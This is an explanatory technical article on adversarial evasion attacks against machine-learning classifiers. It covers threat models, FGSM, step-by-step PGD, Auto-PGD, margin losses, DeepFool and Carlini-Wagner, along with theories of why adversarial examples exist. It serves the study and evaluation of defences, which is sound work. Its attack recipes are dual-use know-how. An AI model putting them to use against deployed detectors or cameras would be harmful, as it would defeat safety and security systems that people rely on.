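# Gradient-based evasion attacks and adversarial patches: how they work, what they do to deployed systems, and how far defences hold

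## What an evasion attack is and what the attacker is assumed to know

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained machine-learning model, but not the model itself, so that the model gives a wrong output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. It may be a photograph with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice, a road sign with a few stickers on it, a pair of printed spectacle frames, or a malicious file padded with harmless content. Most research is on classifiers, which assign an input to one class from a fixed list, and mostly on images, where the values vary smoothly and an attacker can apply calculus directly.

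### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. It computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Often a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so it is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01.

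Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, the internal numbers that determine how the model computes its scores. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and training moves every weight a little way downhill. An evasion attack runs the same calculation with the weights fixed and the pixels free to vary. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, one slope per pixel value. If x is the image, y its correct label and δ the change, then for a small δ

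L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ

To cause an error, an attacker therefore raises the values whose slope is positive and lowers those whose slope is negative. Each pixel has little effect alone, but a photograph has many pixels and their effects add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that this roughly linear behaviour is the main cause of the weakness. Researchers had previously attributed it to the non-linearity of neural networks and to overfitting.

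### Norms and budgets

Researchers limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget, written ε, because an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the new label would be correct. The size is measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed, however large each change is.

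Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 on the original scale, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The change looks at most like faint grain.

The norm determines which changes count as small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and moving every one of them by the full 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 12.2. Turning a single black pixel white gives an ℓ2 length of only 1.7 and an ℓ0 norm of 1, but it exceeds the ℓ∞ budget by a factor of more than thirty. A model can withstand one of these attackers and fail against the other, so a robustness figure is of no use without its norm and ε.

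### Two papers from 2013

Attacks on learned filters are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, lists work from 2004 on evading linear spam filters. It dates the gradient method to 2013, when two groups found it independently.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, though the online version is dated 2017) describes an attack on malware detectors that judge a PDF file by how often certain keywords occur in it. The attack changes the keyword counts in small steps that lower the detector's maliciousness score. Whenever the total change exceeds a set maximum, the attack moves the counts back to the edge of the permitted region. It can only raise the counts, because removing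 objects from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding them is easy. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier that adds up weighted features. An attacker without the trained detector did only slightly worse by training a copy on 100 files that the detector had labelled.

Neural networks seemed to hold up much better in the same test, partly because of the search method. For a network with one hidden layer and an output g between 0 and 1, every slope contains the factor g(1 − g), which is close to zero whenever the network is very sure of its answer. The search therefore had almost no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards the keyword counts of legitimate files, it got past the networks far more often. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a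 2018 survey, credits this line of work with the first evidence that an attacker can evade non-linear malware detectors at the time of use.

The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on images and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They posed the problem the other way round, looking for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the network assign a chosen label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label randomly chosen photographs of other things as "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps.

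Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with adversarial changes whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Some of the adversarial images also fooled networks with a different design or trained on entirely separate data, which later made it practical to attack models whose internals the attacker cannot see.

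### The four parts of a threat model

A claim of robustness is meaningful only if it describes the attacker. Security researchers call this description a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that without a threat model a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For evasion attacks, the threat model must specify the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and by how much.

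NIST classifies the goal of evasion as an integrity violation, because the attacker wants wrong predictions, whereas other attacks aim to interrupt a service or extract private data. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only with the answer the attacker chose, such as "ostrich". In malware detection, the only error useful to an attacker is malware being classified as harmless, since nobody gains by getting a harmless program flagged.

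A white-box attacker, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, its training data and any defences the owner has added. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but study them mainly to test a system against the worst-case adversary and to evaluate possible mitigations. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer should assume that the enemy knows how the system works, because details of the system leak and are then hard to replace. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse does not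 hold.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that gradient attacks are a research tool with little practical relevance to network intrusion detectors, which are designed so that outsiders can neither inspect nor query them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a partial answer. Its threat model assumes, without evidence from observed attacks, that an attacker without gradients can run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. If that is right, the gradient mostly saves the attacker time, and a white-box test still gives useful information about the weaker attacker.

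What the attacker can change depends on where the input comes from. Much of the literature assumes, often without stating it, that the attacker can directly set the pixel values the model receives. In a physical attack, the attacker can alter only an object and doesn't control how light, distance and the lens affect its appearance in the image. An attacker who modifies a file can change its bytes, but the file must still open and function. Methods developed for images often produce outputs that don't correspond to any possible file.

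A norm and an ε are only one way to limit what the attacker may change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes five degrees of freedom, from tightest to loosest. In the first, nobody can tell the changed input from the original. In the second, the change must preserve the content, so that a picture of a particular person still shows that person. The third requires only that the input arouse no suspicion, and the fourth only that it carry some payload, such as an advertisement or a working virus. In the fifth, the attacker may submit anything.

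### Four deployments

An attacker who uses a cloud image-labelling service controls the pixels and receives labels, perhaps with confidence scores, but cannot compute gradients directly because the provider keeps the model's weights. The attacker can instead search by repeated queries, or build an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model the attacker owns, and upload the finished image in the hope that it transfers to the provider's model. Vassilev and colleagues separate score-based attacks, which estimate the gradient from the confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, which need only the label, and they report that recent techniques typically need under 1,000 queries. The provider can make repeated querying difficult. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a social network, for example, might ban a user at the first forbidden upload.

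A model that runs on a phone has its weights stored there. Anyone who extracts them from the app has white-box access and can use any gradient attack. Encrypting the file slows extraction, but the device has to decrypt the weights to use them. Even without extracting the weights, the phone's owner can often query the model as many times as they like, with no provider counting the queries. What the attacker can change also depends on the input channel. An app that opens saved photographs accepts exact pixels, while a face lock accepts only what its sensors record.

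The two phone examples in Gilmer and colleagues require none of this. In one, users of "Not Hotdog", an app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, fooled it with ordinary objects and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, and posted the results online. In the other, a thief with a stolen iPhone X can present anything that physically exists to its face lock.

When a company builds its product on open weights, which anyone can download, keeping the model behind a server hides less from an attacker. If the company runs the model unchanged, the attacker can compute gradients on a private copy and so is effectively a white-box attacker, apart from any filters the company has placed around the model. If the company has trained the model further on its own data, the attack is grey-box, because the attacker knows the architecture and the starting weights but not the final ones. The attacker can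 then use the public version as a close surrogate, and success depends on how much the further training changed the model.

An attacker who targets a camera in a public place may know the model perfectly, if it is public, but cannot set pixel values directly. Usually the attacker cannot see the model's output either, and so cannot search for a pattern by querying it. The attacker has to compute the pattern beforehand, on the model itself or on a surrogate, and the pattern must still work when distance, angle and lighting change. Differences of a few steps in 255 are easily lost between the printed pattern and the camera image, so physical attacks tend to use bold, visible patterns such as the adversarial patch. The perturbation does not have to have a small norm, but it is limited in practice by what the attacker can print, wear or stick to a wall, and by what passers-by will tolerate.

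### The dispute over small-norm limits

The standard research problem fits many settings badly, including the camera. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty defence papers used the same rules, in which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may add a change of norm at most ε. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers compose their images from scratch. A vandal who knows nothing about machine learning can defeat a stop sign completely by knocking it over or putting a bag on it, so the literature's favourite example, a sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it, is not compelling either.

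Small norms also don't measure well what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change in every norm. Training a model to withstand small-norm changes can therefore give it only narrow protection. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defended model for handwritten digits, which was trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background of the images, leaving each digit legible. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, found an error after a median of six queries.

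The paper's sharpest argument concerns the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for a mistake. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, even as they improve the published robustness figure. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a separate subsection. He argued that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and transfer them to other models. Gradient attacks produce errors that meet these conditions, which an occasional misread photograph usually does not.

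Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, gave the most common reply a year later. They grant that the small-norm threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats, but defend it as a minimal test. A model that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, though passing proves little about them. The test also has uses outside security. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

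The reply is strongest where the realistic attacker can do everything the small-norm attacker can and more, as with uploads to a cloud service. For a camera the inference is weaker, because a failure that requires exact control of the pixels may be one that nobody in the street can cause. With that exception, the minimal test remains accepted. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still confines the attacker to a norm ball of radius ε, and argues by the same logic that a model that fails against the simplest one-step gradient attack cannot count as robust in any meaningful sense.

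It is still an open question how much accuracy on clean inputs a defender should give up for robustness. Gilmer and colleagues say designers should assume that any loss makes a system less secure until someone shows otherwise. Goodfellow proposed weighting errors on clean and adversarial inputs by how often an attacker is present, but nobody has measured that frequency for most deployed systems.

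## Attacks that maximise the error within a fixed budget

An attacker who has the model's weights looks for the change δ that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y) within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. A targeted attacker instead minimises the loss for the label they want, under the same limits. Deep networks have no simple formula for the best δ, so attackers search for a good one. Search methods differ in how much computation they need and how easily they get stuck at a poor solution.

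### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Suppose the linear approximation of the loss is exact, and write gᵢ for the slope at pixel value i. Each pixel value then adds δᵢgᵢ to the loss, and the ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. With δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε, the largest possible value of δᵢgᵢ is ε|gᵢ|. The attacker gets it by moving the full distance ε in the direction of the slope. The exact solution is therefore

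δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

and it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is fast because it needs only one gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same reasoning gives a change that points along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

A linear classifier for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If its weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, the sign step at ε = 8/255 moves the score by

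0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

although no pixel value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Say the classifier has two classes and gives an image a score of 0.9, which corresponds to a probability of 71% for the correct class. The attack lowers the score to −0.06 and the probability to just under 50%, so the label flips. Random noise of the same size achieves almost nothing. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.017, some 55 times less. The same cancellation helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues needed so much more noise than adversarial change to damage a digit classifier.

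FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier, because its loss always rises as the correct class's score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

For neural networks FGSM is only an approximation, but it worked well in the original tests. The main tests used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, again with ε = 0.25. This budget is large, but MNIST pixels record little more than ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. A softmax classifier with no hidden layer misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs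 in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. The CIFAR-10 pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 after preprocessing, so this ε isn't directly comparable with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio repeated the sign step several times with a smaller step size, an attack called the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated it as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints. They also started it from random points. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack runs as follows.

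1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the sign of its slope.
4. Project the image back into the budget: if a value is now more than ε from its original, set it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip every value to the valid range for pixels.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
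7. Restart from a new random point if time allows, and keep the image with the highest loss.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, the random start might move a pixel from 120 to 123 on the 0-to-255 scale. If its slope stays positive, the pixel then moves to 125, 127 and 129, which the projection reduces to 128. A pixel that began at 250 could reach 258 under the budget alone, but clipping limits it to 255.

The steps have to add up to at least 2ε, because a pixel that starts at one end of its permitted range may need to travel that far to reach the other. A later version of the paper therefore uses 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100, a total of 2.5ε, so that the attack can reach the edge of the budget from any starting point and still move along it.

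PGD beats a single step when the loss is curved, because it measures the slope again after every step. In a one-pixel example, changing the pixel by δ changes the loss by 6δ − δ², and the budget ε is 8. The slope at the original image is positive, so FGSM, which uses only that slope, moves the pixel all the way to δ = 8, where the loss is 16 lower than at the start. PGD with steps of size 1 climbs to δ = 3, where the loss is 9 higher, and stops there because the slope is zero. In a real network, changing one group of pixels can also change the slopes for the others, because many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs, and the change can switch these units on or off.

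Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD at ε = 8/255 on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet, which is a common type of image network. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 27.5% and PGD reduced it to 0.8%. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.3, FGSM alone reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

In *Evasion Attacks*, a small teaching study, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran FGSM and a 20-step PGD on the same undefended MNIST network. The gap between the two attacks depended on the budget.

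| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet (Mądry and colleagues) | 8/255 | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 wide ResNet (Mądry and colleagues) | 8/255 | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| MNIST network (Hummel and colleagues) | 0.02 | 98.63% | 97.67% | 97.58% |
| same | 0.10 | 98.63% | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| same | 0.15 | 98.63% | 60.20% | 32.47% |
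| same | 0.20 | 98.63% | 27.89% | 6.02% |
| same | 0.30 | 98.63% | 1.72% | 0.41% |

At the smallest budget the loss is close to linear, so the extra steps gain almost nothing. The gap between one step and PGD is widest at the middle budgets, and at ε = 0.30 one step is enough to cause an error on nearly every image. The PGD figures for the larger budgets probably overstate the network's robustness a little, because twenty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.2, while the permitted range at ε = 0.15 is already 0.3 wide.

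A search that only climbs can stop at a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss further although a much higher point exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues looked for such maxima by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as points chosen at random within the budget, but for each image the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Hummel and colleagues saw the same stability in a much smaller test, where accuracy stayed between 32.36% and 32.54% over five random starts at ε = 0.15.

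From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. A later version of their paper reports an exception, an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. PGD with an ℓ2 budget could hardly fool this network, even with changes large enough to alter what the digit was. An attack that used no gradients showed that the network was much weaker than it had appeared under PGD. The likely cause was that its first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which left PGD without a useful gradient. This is called gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient no longer leads to them.

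### Auto-PGD and the step size

PGD can also fail because of a poorly chosen step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a large iteration count is weak evidence of a strong attack. The paper's Auto-PGD attack sets the step size automatically, and the user chooses only the number of iterations.

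Auto-PGD begins with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, so that early steps can cross from one side to the other. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step, from the current image xᵏ to a candidate z. It then combines the candidate with the previous movement:

xᵏ⁺¹ = P(xᵏ + 0.75(z − xᵏ) + 0.25(xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹))

where P is the projection back into the budget and the valid pixel range. The last term is momentum. It keeps a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the search while the steps are large.

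Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the permitted region, then takes smaller ones to refine the best result. It decides whether to halve the step at set checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step was not halved at that checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

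Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It did worse mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. The average gain was modest, with a mean robust accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step version.

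### Choosing the loss

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. Write z_y for the score of the correct class before the softmax and p_y for its probability afterwards. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i∇ₓz_i

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0. Every term in the gradient then has a factor close to zero. Confident networks stopped the keyword attack of Biggio and colleagues in the same way.

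A sign step ignores the size of a slope, so a small gradient does no harm in exact arithmetic. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough slope rounds to zero and has no sign. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 10 points above the other. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.00005, which a computer handles easily. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the network's decisions unchanged but lowers that probability to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, below the normal range of 32-bit arithmetic. A defence can therefore look robust merely because its scores are large.

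Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original scores, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, and 100 iterations of PGD had little effect. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's predictions, made the attack much more effective.

A margin loss avoids the problem by using the scores directly. The version that Carlini and Wagner introduced, usually called the CW loss, is the highest wrong score minus the correct score:

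CW = max z_i − z_y, over the wrong classes i

The CW loss is positive exactly when the network gives a wrong answer. Its gradient is the difference between two score gradients, without the probabilities that shrink the cross-entropy gradient. But the CW loss still scales with the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the CW loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 12, 9 and 4, with the first class correct, the CW loss is −3 and the DLR loss is −3/8. If all three scores are a hundred times larger, the CW loss becomes −300 and the DLR loss stays the same.

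On the same 43 networks, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with DLR. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered measured robustness by around five points, while the adaptive step size lowered it by less than two. On individual networks, the CW loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. Croce and Hein included Auto-PGD with both cross-entropy and DLR in AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks.

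### Why these inputs exist

The success of FGSM led Goodfellow and colleagues to attribute adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. In the worked example, the score shift grows with the number of inputs if ε and the average size of the weights stay fixed. Designers also choose nearly linear units because they make networks easier to train. When the researchers varied ε along the FGSM direction for an MNIST digit, the class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers covered long, continuous ranges of ε. This is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny isolated pockets.

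They also tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near learned reference points and is therefore much less linear. FGSM still caused an error rate of 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Averaging several networks helped far less, as an ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the images when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

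The PGD results show that the linear explanation is incomplete. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, PGD could do no better than FGSM, but the wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD. Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial changes that pointed against the gradient at the original image, and the link with that gradient weakened as the changes grew. Linearity explains how many small changes can add up, but not why training makes a network sensitive to patterns that people can't see.

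Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A useful non-robust feature helps predict the label on clean images, but a small change to the image can reverse its prediction. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network uses both robust and non-robust features.

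Their main experiment tested whether non-robust features carry real information. They chose a new label for each training image and made a small adversarial change so that a standard network assigned that label. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog, but the network classified it as a cat and the new dataset labelled it "cat". To a person, the whole dataset looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

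With labels chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and a network trained on the original data reached 95.3%. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. If dogs were labelled as cats, a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would call every ordinary dog a cat. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed wrong labels. The adversarial changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

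In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. This result is hard to explain with a purely linear account, because the type of network and the training method were ordinary and only the data had changed.

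The researchers also analysed a simple case mathematically, with two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution. An accurate classifier gives a large weight to any direction in which the images of a class hardly vary, because that direction is very informative. A small change to the pixels along that direction then changes the score a great deal. In this model, vulnerability comes exactly from the mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and those that the attacker's norm measures.

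One of the two main objections that Ilyas and colleagues report comes from Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features. A network trained on them learned nothing that carried over to ordinary images. So the theory doesn't cover every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" to distinguish them from attacks that exploit features of the data.

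Gabriel Goh raised the other objection, that an adversarial change may also slightly alter robust features, so some visible information could leak into the mislabelled dataset. He found that leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy in the random-label version. Leakage is a less plausible explanation for the harder version, where the visible content points strongly to the wrong label. The experiment is good evidence that non-robust features exist and that networks use them, but it doesn't show what share of adversarial examples they cause.

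More recently, researchers have studied how networks store these features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if most features are absent from most inputs, a network can represent many more than n features by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it means that activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs this interference is small and the network can suppress it. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features at once, so that their combined effect on a target feature is large. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops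 the same idea, with PGD as the attack.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks, varying how often features appeared in the data, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

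The evidence from a real network is weaker. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features, on versions of the image classifier ResNet18 with different degrees of adversarial training. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which is what less superposition would produce. But the error is an indirect measure, and the researchers had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and test whether robustness changed too. Only the toy-network experiments support the claim that superposition affects robustness. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the adversarial changes in the mislabelled-data experiment contain overlapping combinations of useful features, so that experiment alone can't decide between the two theories.

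Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join them using the same kind of toy network, in which he built 30 features to be robust and 70 to be non-robust. Adversarial training discarded exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while ordinary training discarded none at two of those levels. The match is less impressive because he made the non-robust features thirty times weaker than the robust ones and set the attack's budget at a tenth of the average input's length. That budget comes to roughly 1, while a non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker could overwhelm any of them. He also tested only levels of sparsity at which adversarial training consistently discards more features. The network only reconstructed numbers, with no images or classes, and Elimadi names real networks as the next step.

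## Attacks that seek the smallest, sparsest or most reusable change

An attack with a fixed budget gives a yes-or-no result for each image. At ε = 8/255, an image that fails after a change of 1/255 counts the same as one that fails only at 7.9/255. An attacker can instead drop the budget and look for the smallest change that alters the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖, such that the label of x + δ differs from y and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1

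The length of the smallest δ that causes an error is the image's distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the model's two highest scores are equal. A tester who knows this distance for every test image can calculate robust accuracy at any ε, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that lie further than ε from the boundary. A search can miss the nearest error, so the distance it finds is only an upper bound on the true distance, and a lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

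Szegedy and colleagues used this version of the problem to produce their adversarial images. A label jumps between classes and has no slope to optimise, so they minimised c‖δ‖₂² plus the loss for the target label, where the constant c sets the weight of distance relative to the loss. They used L-BFGS, a general optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and accepts limits on each variable. The L-BFGS attack keeps the closest image that gets the target label. It is slow because it repeats the optimisation for different values of c.

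### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a case that has an exact answer. A linear two-class classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and picks the class by the sign of f. To reach the boundary, a change r must satisfy w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of w·r is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, and it reaches this limit only when r is parallel to w. The shortest change therefore runs at right angles to the boundary:

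r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

For the ℓ∞ norm, the corresponding limit is ‖w‖₁‖r‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is then −(f(x)/‖w‖₁)·sign(w), which is an FGSM step of exactly the size needed.

Take the classifier with 3,072 inputs again, let every weight have magnitude 0.01, and suppose an image scores 0.5. Then

ℓ2 distance = 0.5 / (0.01 × √3,072) ≈ 0.90

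ℓ∞ distance = 0.5 / (0.01 × 3,072) ≈ 0.0163, or about 4.2/255

This image would count as safe in a test at ε = 4/255 and as broken in one at 8/255. If the weights varied in size around the same average, the ℓ∞ distance would stay the same but the ℓ2 distance would shrink, because the attacker could concentrate the change on the inputs with larger weights.

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats. Suppose the score along one direction is 12 − 8δ + δ², where δ is the size of the change, which puts the boundary at δ = 2. At the start the score is 12 and the slope is −8, so the first step goes to 1.5. There the score is 2.25 and the slope is −5, so the second step adds 0.45 and reaches 1.95. A third step reaches about 1.999, and DeepFool then lengthens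 the total change by 2% to cross the boundary, ending at 2.04. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class and steps towards the nearest. It always takes the step that looks best at the time, so it may not find the smallest change overall.

On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds and FGSM took 0.18. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which is designed for the ℓ∞ norm and had to use one ε for all images. Measured in ℓ∞, FGSM's changes were roughly two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

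Measuring robustness precisely matters when judging defences. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an already trained network further on FGSM examples, measurements made with FGSM overstated the gain in robustness and missed an initial loss that DeepFool detected.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the penalty method of the L-BFGS attack and changed almost every part of it. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack solves

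minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(max zᵢ − z_t, −κ), over the classes i other than t

This f is a targeted version of the CW loss with a confidence term κ, and it is positive while another class leads. Once the target leads by κ, f stays constant at −κ, so only the distance term affects the search, and it pulls the image back towards the original. With κ = 0 the search settles at the decision boundary. A larger κ requires a larger change to the image but produces a more confident misclassification.

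Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on MNIST. With randomly chosen targets, attacks using the margin between scores succeeded on every image, while those using the margin between probabilities succeeded on 44%. The cause is again the tiny gradient of a confident softmax. The average slope of a probability-based objective was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end, so the distance term has almost no effect.

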